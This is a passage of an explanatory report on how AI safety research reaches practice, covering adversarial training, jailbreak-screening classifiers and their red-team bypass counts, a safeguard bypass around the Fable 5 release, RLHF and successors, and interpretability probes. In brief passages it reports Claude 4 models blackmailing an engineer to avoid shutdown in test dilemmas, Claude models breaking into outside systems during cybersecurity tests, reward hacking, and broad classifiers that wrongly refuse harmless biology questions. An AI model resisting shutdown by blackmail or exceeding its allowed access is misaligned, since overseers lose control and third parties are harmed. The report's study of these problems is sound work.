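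The type of property being verified explains more. Division by zero is a fault in almost any program, so nobody needs to debate whether it is acceptable. With ACAS Xu, people had to decide what the networks should do, and they changed their minds about one property after seeing the results. Specifying correct behavior is even harder for a network that detects runways in camera images, because nobody can write an inequality that picks out every image containing a runway.

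Proofs could also save Airbus money, because it already had software to certify and expensive tests that proofs could replace. Collins Aerospace's 2019 slides on traditional formal methods give "to reduce costs" as the real reason for using them. For a neural network, by contrast, a proof is mostly extra work, at least until regulators agree on which tests it could replace.

The standard in force when Airbus began using proofs for ordinary software also allowed formal methods as an alternative to the usual checks. In 2011, ten years after Airbus started, RTCA published DO-333, a supplement that explains how a proof can meet particular objectives of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Developers must justify their claim that the method never declares a property true when it might be false, and they must still run some tests on the real hardware. DO-333 gave a clearer legal basis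 to something engineers were already doing. ED-324, by contrast, would come before most companies have any such practice to build on.

Verification of neural networks has reached level 2 with ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on assessing their robustness with formal methods. In aviation it has not quite reached that level, because EASA is still exploring it and ED-324 is unpublished. No regulator is known to require it, and Collins's trials don't show routine use. The planned retraining of an ACAS Xu network falls short of level 5, because simulations had already revealed the fault and the network was a prototype. Proofs about ordinary flight software have reached level 4 at Airbus.

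## Defences against adversarial examples

Engineers often use verifiers to check that a network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Ordinary networks tend to fail these checks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* recounts how Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that changes almost invisible to people could make a network mislabel an image, for instance a cat as a dog. One defence is to formally prove that a network is robust. The best-known alternative is adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples.

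### Small changes and adversarial training

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, add up the results, and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. If someone shifts every number up or down by 1 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total moves by about 0.4. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each shift to lower the total by about 151. Neither change would be visible. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough to have the same weakness.

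To compare defences, researchers need a definition of a "small" change. Most use the norm-bounded threat model. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In this one, the attacker may change the input x by any δ whose size, ‖δ‖, is at most ε. The most common measure of size, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the input.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of the network's error, as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change the attacker could make:

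min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and E is the average over the training data. Finding the exact worst change is usually too hard, so the training program approximates it in several small steps, each in a direction that increases the loss, trimming the total change whenever it exceeds ε. It then updates the weights using the altered image. With seven steps, each update takes about eight times as much computing as usual.

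Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised this formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They tested it on small images in ten categories, with ε set to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255:

| Training | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced errors under attack but more than doubled them on ordinary images. A company would get more correct answers from the adversarially trained network only if attackers had altered more than about 16% of its inputs. If a mistake under attack did 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, that network would be the better choice once attackers had altered more than about 1%. Later researchers reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary images in this benchmark, but they used much larger networks and far more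 training data.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. They broke six completely and one partly, but did not break adversarial training.

The literature kept growing anyway, to about 16,500 entries on the Carlini and Waseda lists by September 2026. In May 2026, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, a wider field than adversarial examples. Among the cited papers from the three main computer-vision conferences, where adversarial examples have long been a popular topic, there were between 4.6 and 17 attack papers for every defence paper.

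### What practitioners reported

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues spoke to developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Only five organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

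The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by sending it many queries | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data from the model's answers | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger in the model | 4 |
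| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial example | Alters an input | 2 |
| Physical adversarial example | Alters a real object, such as a road sign | 0 |

The choices add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one, so at least one figure is slightly wrong. Adversarial examples still clearly rank low. None of the organisations seems to have built cars or drones, which may explain the zero.

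*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports 15 interviews with practitioners. Thirteen interviewees mentioned a defence, and all 13 named ordinary security measures such as passwords and encryption. Only eight mentioned a defence specific to machine learning.

In their 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about the most pressing security problems before naming any attack, and three people brought up adversarial examples. About half thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely. People who dismissed adversarial examples most often said that an attacker could not reach the model's inputs, that the threat didn't apply to their product, or that nobody would bother. Respondents who had already seen someone get around a system, or expected to, reported more protective measures, which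 suggests that companies respond to attacks when they see them.

Mink and colleagues asked why companies lacked defences. Nearly half of their 21 interviewees had never heard of the subject, and 20 had not implemented a defence. They found three groups of obstacles:

- **Motivation and learning.** Employers, clients and courses rarely asked for this knowledge, and interviewees found the research papers hard to understand or apply.
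- **Judging the risk.** Interviewees didn't know how to test whether their own models were vulnerable.
- **Organisation.** Nobody was clearly responsible for defending the model, the machine-learning and security teams seldom talked to each other, and there were few defences ready for production.

Only one interviewee, who worked for a defence contractor, recalled a task that explicitly took adversarial attacks into account. He said his team saw them "all the time".

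The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It surveyed 12 professionals and separately tried out two security exercises with students at Carnegie Mellon University. Among the professionals, concern about attacks was associated with work experience in security (p = 0.035), while the result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056). With only 12 people, a single different answer could reverse that difference. Kakkad and colleagues recruited partly at a women's cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. The students found the exercises engaging, which is relevant to the first of Mink's obstacles.

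All of these samples are small or unrepresentative, but their results are similar. Ordinary companies knew little about adversarial examples, worried more about other things and rarely defended against them.

### Research attackers and real attackers

One explanation is that researchers studied an attacker whom companies seldom meet. This norm-bounded attacker can make only tiny changes to an input, whereas a spammer can rewrite the whole message as long as it still sells something. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply knock the sign over.

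The practitioners' examples fit this explanation. An interviewee in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* described common criminals who committed semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it, probably without knowing that the research field existed. One respondent told Grosse and colleagues about users who tried different comments to learn what set off a spam filter, then shared what they found. Another reported job seekers who spammed a recruitment system. Adversarial training with a small ε would do little to stop any of these people. Limiting the number of attempts or having staff review suspicious cases might do more.

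*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) criticises earlier work for concentrating on defences inside the model and neglecting the options of changing the larger system or having a manager accept the risk. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also recommends considering the whole system, but warns that ordinary security practice doesn't transfer easily to machine learning. Rejecting invalid inputs, for example, is a basic precaution in most software, but it is hard to say what makes a photograph invalid.

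The mismatch between research and practice is easy to exaggerate. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the six most-studied attacks with what 271 practitioners reported about their systems. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often gave the attacker information that real attackers rarely have. Grosse and colleagues say that many research settings are "rather artificial" but that even these are hard to solve. This is a fair defence of the research, because a network that fails against tiny changes can't be safe against attackers who can make larger ones. But it gives a company little reason to adopt the results, since a partial solution to the artificial problem may not stop its actual attackers.

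### Defences that companies do not publish

The other explanation is that companies do defend their models but rarely publish how. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* quotes a review of model stealing whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack, which may be a sign of this. It also describes how academic incentives favour attacks. An attack paper needs to break only one system under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Universities can demonstrate a weakness with modest resources, but they are poorly equipped to build and maintain protection for a product with many users.

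Companies may keep their defences secret, so the lack of published defences is weak evidence that they use none. Secrecy is a much less likely explanation for what Mink and colleagues heard in interviews, because the interviewees were describing their own work and had no obvious reason to hide a defence. The two kinds of evidence may concern different companies. A large platform that fights spam and fraud every day probably has defences it doesn't discuss, and few of its engineers would be in a sample of freelancers. There is therefore good evidence that ordinary companies don't use these defences, but it is uncertain whether the largest ones do.

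### Classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs

AI laboratories face determined attackers. Anyone with an account can try to talk a chatbot into helping with a weapon or a cyberattack, as often as they like and in any words they choose. The laboratories train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks. Some laboratories have therefore added classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that screen the conversation and can block an answer.

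Anthropic published its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. A language model generates examples from the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

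The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers estimated the cost increase by counting the text each classifier would have to process in 1,000 real exchanges and applying Anthropic's own prices.

The first version was also vulnerable to attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. This cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To save money, they added a cheap classifier that checks every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total in one version. In the final design, this first classifier is a probe, which reads the chatbot's internal calculations and is very cheap to run.

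Paid attackers tried to get each design to answer eight dangerous questions. A bypass counted as serious if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Design | Serious bypasses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 |

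Each improvement on its own could be partly luck. At the first design's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four serious bypasses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight bypasses where the first design's rate would have produced about 19. But the questions and rewards changed between some rounds, and experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design.

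The reduction in overhead is clearer, with the final system adding about 1% to computing costs. When Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on real traffic, it flagged one in 2,000 exchanges, compared with about one in 260 for the first version. Adversarial training always had far more overhead relative to the protection it offered.

The development of the classifiers drew partly on research on adversarial examples, especially the practice of testing a defence against people who adapt their attacks to it. The classifiers don't, however, use the min-max formula.

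### Classifiers and the release of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

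Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, the new classifier may have done more to settle the dispute than to prevent harm. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The biology safeguards affected the release more directly. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this as deliberate, because refining the classifiers first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%.

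The false-refusal rate of 0.05% therefore doesn't apply to Fable 5, which had much broader classifiers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports, citing Anthropic, that fewer than 5% of sessions included a request that went to the weaker model. A session can include many requests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active. Anthropic says that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than the company's less capable Opus 5.

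In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues listed the lack of a severity score for machine-learning vulnerabilities among the gaps in industry practice. Anthropic, with input from other companies, has now drafted one for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from 0 to 4 and depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Unlike the norm-bounded model, the score measures what the attacker gains, not how much the input has changed.

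### Uneven protection

Other laboratories' safeguards vary widely. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but simple attacks got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. One of these attacks was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model.

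The test used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added classifiers. Classifiers would not help with downloaded copies, because whoever runs a copy can leave them out.

FAR.AI compared four other models in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Covering every field tested took $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. These amounts apply only to FAR.AI's tools, and a skilled attacker might do better, but the gap is too large to dismiss. FAR.AI says other developers already had working defences against every weakness it found. A lack of published methods therefore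 can't explain the gap, though some companies may lack the staff or incentive to use them.

Adversarial training is at level 2. NIST describes it in voluntary guidance on attacks and defences. The European Union's AI Act requires measures against adversarial examples in high-risk systems "where appropriate", but doesn't prescribe adversarial training. There is little evidence that developers use it routinely. Classifiers that screen chatbots have reached level 4 at Anthropic and, judging by FAR.AI's results, probably at some of its competitors. They reached level 5 with Fable 5, although the evidence that they changed the timing of the release comes mainly from Anthropic.

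## Training from human preferences

Classifiers like those around Fable 5 back up the chatbot's own training. Most methods for that training derive from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of text on web pages, and the most likely continuation often isn't a useful answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced a list of other story ideas. InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, wrote the story.

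### Comparisons, reward model, optimisation

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which gave it a reasonable starting model. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a score r(x, y). The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

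P(A preferred) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 82%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise

loss = −E[ ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ]

where y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other one, and E is the average over all the comparisons. If the contractor chose A, this pair contributes −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the contractor chose B, it contributes 1.70, and training moves the two scores strongly towards each other.

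In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02. Suppose an answer is 200 tokens (word fragments) long, and the model has become twice as likely as the starting model to choose each one. The penalty is 0.02 × 200 × ln 2, or about 2.8, which is more than the difference in score between A and B.

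*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model has seen. A reward model's scores for unfamiliar text can be badly wrong, so without the penalty the language model could learn to write text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The size of β matters a good deal. Contractors rated InstructGPT poorly when β was 0 and when it was 2.

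### From Atari games to ChatGPT

RLHF began as safety research that wasn't aimed at a product. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to train AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they connected this problem to concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

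Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The program learned most of the tasks from between 30 minutes and five hours of this feedback, which covered less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious formula.

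Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to language, training models to summarise Reddit posts. They asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. People preferred the summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Summary length explained part of RLHF's advantage over imitation, about a third in a comparison of larger models. In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor, so Stiennon's team trained its labellers closely and kept checking that they agreed with the researchers.

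InstructGPT extended this from one task to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written introduction to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

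OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its paid service in January 2022 and used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released that November. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes RLHF as a default ingredient in many language models.

### Why RLHF sold itself

RLHF did make GPT-3 worse at some other tasks. OpenAI reduced the damage by mixing in more of GPT-3's original training text during the last step. The results for the largest models were:

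| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, with no worked examples in the prompt | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

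All rows except the third are for prompts that included a few worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues describe the remaining losses as minimal, which is fair for most rows but not the third, where the score fell by almost half. Few customers would have noticed, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

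The method also needed little computing. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. A good part of that went on protecting the model's other skills, since mixing in the original text roughly doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending money on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. They also warned that any alignment technique that greatly reduced performance might not be adopted.

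A company could therefore adopt RLHF without caring about safety, and could add the method to a model it had already trained. The people who developed RLHF worked at a company that was selling language models, so they didn't need to persuade outside engineers to read a paper. This is still the usual arrangement. Anthropic, for example, describes its alignment researchers as developing the methods, environments and datasets that it uses to train its chatbot, Claude.

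### Successors in production

The later methods that reached released models mostly keep the comparisons or the reward and change where they come from.

**Constitutional AI**, from Anthropic, replaces many of the human judgements with a model's. The model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a written list of principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, a model chooses which of two answers fits the principles better, and these choices train the reward model. Dung and Mai say the main attraction is scale, because a model can produce far more comparisons than contractors can. Anthropic confirmed in *Claude's Constitution* (2023) that it trained Claude this way. The method has changed a lot since then. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training recent models on documents about the constitution, on answers that follow it,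 and by reinforcement learning in varied settings.

**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO), developed at Stanford University, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a model which has fully optimised R satisfies r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's, so the language model can replace the reward model in the loss given earlier. For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made answer A ten times as likely as at the start and answer B a tenth as likely. Their scores are 0.23 and −0.23, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 61%. If people nearly always prefer A, training will keep widening the gap between the scores.

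DPO replaces delicate reinforcement learning with ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs, which makes it attractive to teams with modest resources. Mistral used it for a version of its Mixtral model, and Meta reported using it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Variants followed quickly. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists one that needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each answer instead of pairs.

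**Deliberative alignment**, a method from OpenAI, teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI announced the method in December 2024 and said it had already used it for its o-series reasoning models.

**Inoculation prompting** is meant to stop a model from learning bad behaviour that its training data or rewards accidentally encourage. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training, then leaves it out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, the paper that proposed the name, Tan and colleagues give the example of training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If each training prompt tells the model to always speak in Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed, presumably because the instruction already accounts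 for the Spanish.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues independently developed the same idea in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) as a remedy for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is rewarded. Several of them were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, a good instruction can be difficult to choose in advance, and longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it was using the technique to train Claude.

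| Method | Origin | Published | Early use in a released model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind | June 2017 | InstructGPT, default from January 2022 | About 4½ years |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
| DPO | Stanford University | May 2023 | Mixtral, December 2023 | 7 months |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | None |
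| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic and others | October 2025 | Claude, reported November 2025 | About a month at most |

The lag between publication and use has become much shorter, but this is partly because in 2017 there was no chatbot to put RLHF into. Companies can also decide when to publish, so a lag of zero may only mean that a company used a method for some time before describing it. DPO is the most informative case, because its inventors had no product and companies still adopted it within months. The evidence of use comes from the companies in every case, although they had little obvious reason to claim a method they didn't use.

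### Debate and amplification

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed two methods for questions where people can't. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The researchers hoped that true claims would be easier to argue for than false ones, since each side can expose the other's mistakes. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts and gives them to AI assistants. Because the person can do more with the assistants than alone, the next model learns to imitate their combined result. The cycle then repeats with better assistants.

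Neither has become a standard training method, and as of December 2026 no leading laboratory appears to have reported training its released models with either one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that discussion of scalable oversight, the field both belong to, has been mostly theoretical. There have been promising experiments, such as the one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), where people judged questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time after following a debate between two models, compared with 60% without help. But this tested only whether debate helps a judge, which is the first thing it would have to do to be useful in training.

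Paul Christiano co-wrote all three RLHF papers described above and also the amplification and debate proposals, most of them while he worked at OpenAI, so who invented the methods doesn't explain the difference in uptake. Dung and Mai offer a technical reason. Companies now give a model most of its abilities in the first stage of training and adjust its behaviour afterwards, and RLHF fits into the second stage. Debate and amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and alignment in the same process, so a company would have to change much more to use them.

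A simpler reason, probably at least as important, is that a contractor in 2022 could usually tell which of two emails or story openings was better, so customers gained little from a method for judging answers that people can't judge themselves. Such methods may become more useful as models write more code than anyone can read. Parts of these ideas may also be in use under other names, since a model that criticises an answer for a human rater acts much like one side of a debate.

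### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's 2026 study approached the same problem from another direction, by asking whether AI systems could do the research. It used a test called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model teaches a larger one. The small model stands in for people and the larger one for an AI system that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieves:

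score = (result after weak teaching − weak teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

Two human researchers spent seven days on four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. Anthropic then tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The trial produced nothing to put into production, but it is only weak evidence that the approach can't work at scale, because Anthropic tried just one method with a simple way of scoring.

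*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was closer to what laboratories do. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten common failures, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The methods reduced all ten failures in small models, and the improvements carried over to a test the automated researchers had never seen. Most of the methods were variations on published techniques. For instance, 95% of those against power seeking used preference optimisation, usually DPO.

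For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also compared the automated methods with ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, and the best automated method beat the best human idea every time. They acknowledge that the comparison favors the automated methods. The human researchers submitted written ideas they couldn't revise, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

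Anthropic's summary reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the full report shows that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten of the chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to pass a check that only catches falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if chance alone determined whether each score rose or fell, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because several of the tests share a starting model. The methods probably do weaken instruction following, the ability that made RLHF popular.

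Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of only about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of simulated conversations used to measure the score, while Anthropic's own training must also address many problems outside the ten. Anthropic presents the work as an experiment and plans more of it on production-grade models. It doesn't report using the resulting data or methods in any model it has released.

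### Whether RLHF left the hard problems open

Arguably, RLHF spread because it made a better product, and we can learn little from its success about aligning more capable systems. The InstructGPT paper contains a lot of support for this view. OpenAI asked its contractors to prioritise helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The resulting model gave detailed tips on stealing from a grocery store, and was more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to use biased and offensive language.

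A reward model also picks up the habits of the people who train it. OpenAI's instructions encouraged contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. This may be why InstructGPT said there was no way to accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was no single set of preferences to learn. These faults are easy to spot, but if raters can't recognise a bad answer, RLHF may reward it without anyone noticing.

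Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. But they argued that work on current models shows what works and what fails, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems, such as debate and amplification, use RLHF as a building block.

Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. In tests using fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of the relevant data was standard RLHF chat data with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

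The obvious fix, training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas, reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model from RLHF worked even less well. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice was far more effective. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and reduced the rate to about 1%. Anthropic has since changed how it trains its models. Ouyang and colleagues had this kind of learning from failure in mind, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done it without a deployed model to study.

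In 2026, however, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The objection therefore seems right about RLHF as a method, which works where people can judge the behaviour and the training covers the situation. It is less convincing as a criticism of the research, because RLHF gave laboratories models useful enough to deploy, and many of the harder problems first became visible in deployment.

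RLHF and its successors have reached level 4 at the leading AI laboratories, and no regulator seems to require any of them. InstructGPT also reached level 5 because OpenAI replaced its default model with one trained using the method, though the evidence comes from OpenAI. Debate, amplification and the methods from Anthropic's automated researchers remain at level 1.

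## Interpretability: sparse autoencoders and probes

RLHF and its successors train a model based on its behavior, so a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons can go unnoticed. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside the model. Some want to understand how the whole model works, while others only want to detect something specific, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. So far, detection has been much easier to put into a product.

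### Activations, probes and features

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each layer. Unlike the model's weights, which stay the same after training, the activations depend on the text.

A linear probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations. It estimates the probability p that some property is present, for instance that the user wants to cause harm:

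p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a learned constant, and σ is the function that RLHF's reward model uses to turn scores into probabilities. Suppose x had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1. The products of the matching entries add up to 3, and adding b gives a score of 2, which σ turns into a probability of 88%. Training requires labeled examples, so developers have to know in advance what they are looking for.

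A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites x as a sum of a few "features", which it picks from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given token. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − (c + Σ fᵢdᵢ)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where c is a learned constant. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of x, and the second penalises using many features. Ideally each feature then corresponds to something a person can name. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of such concepts.

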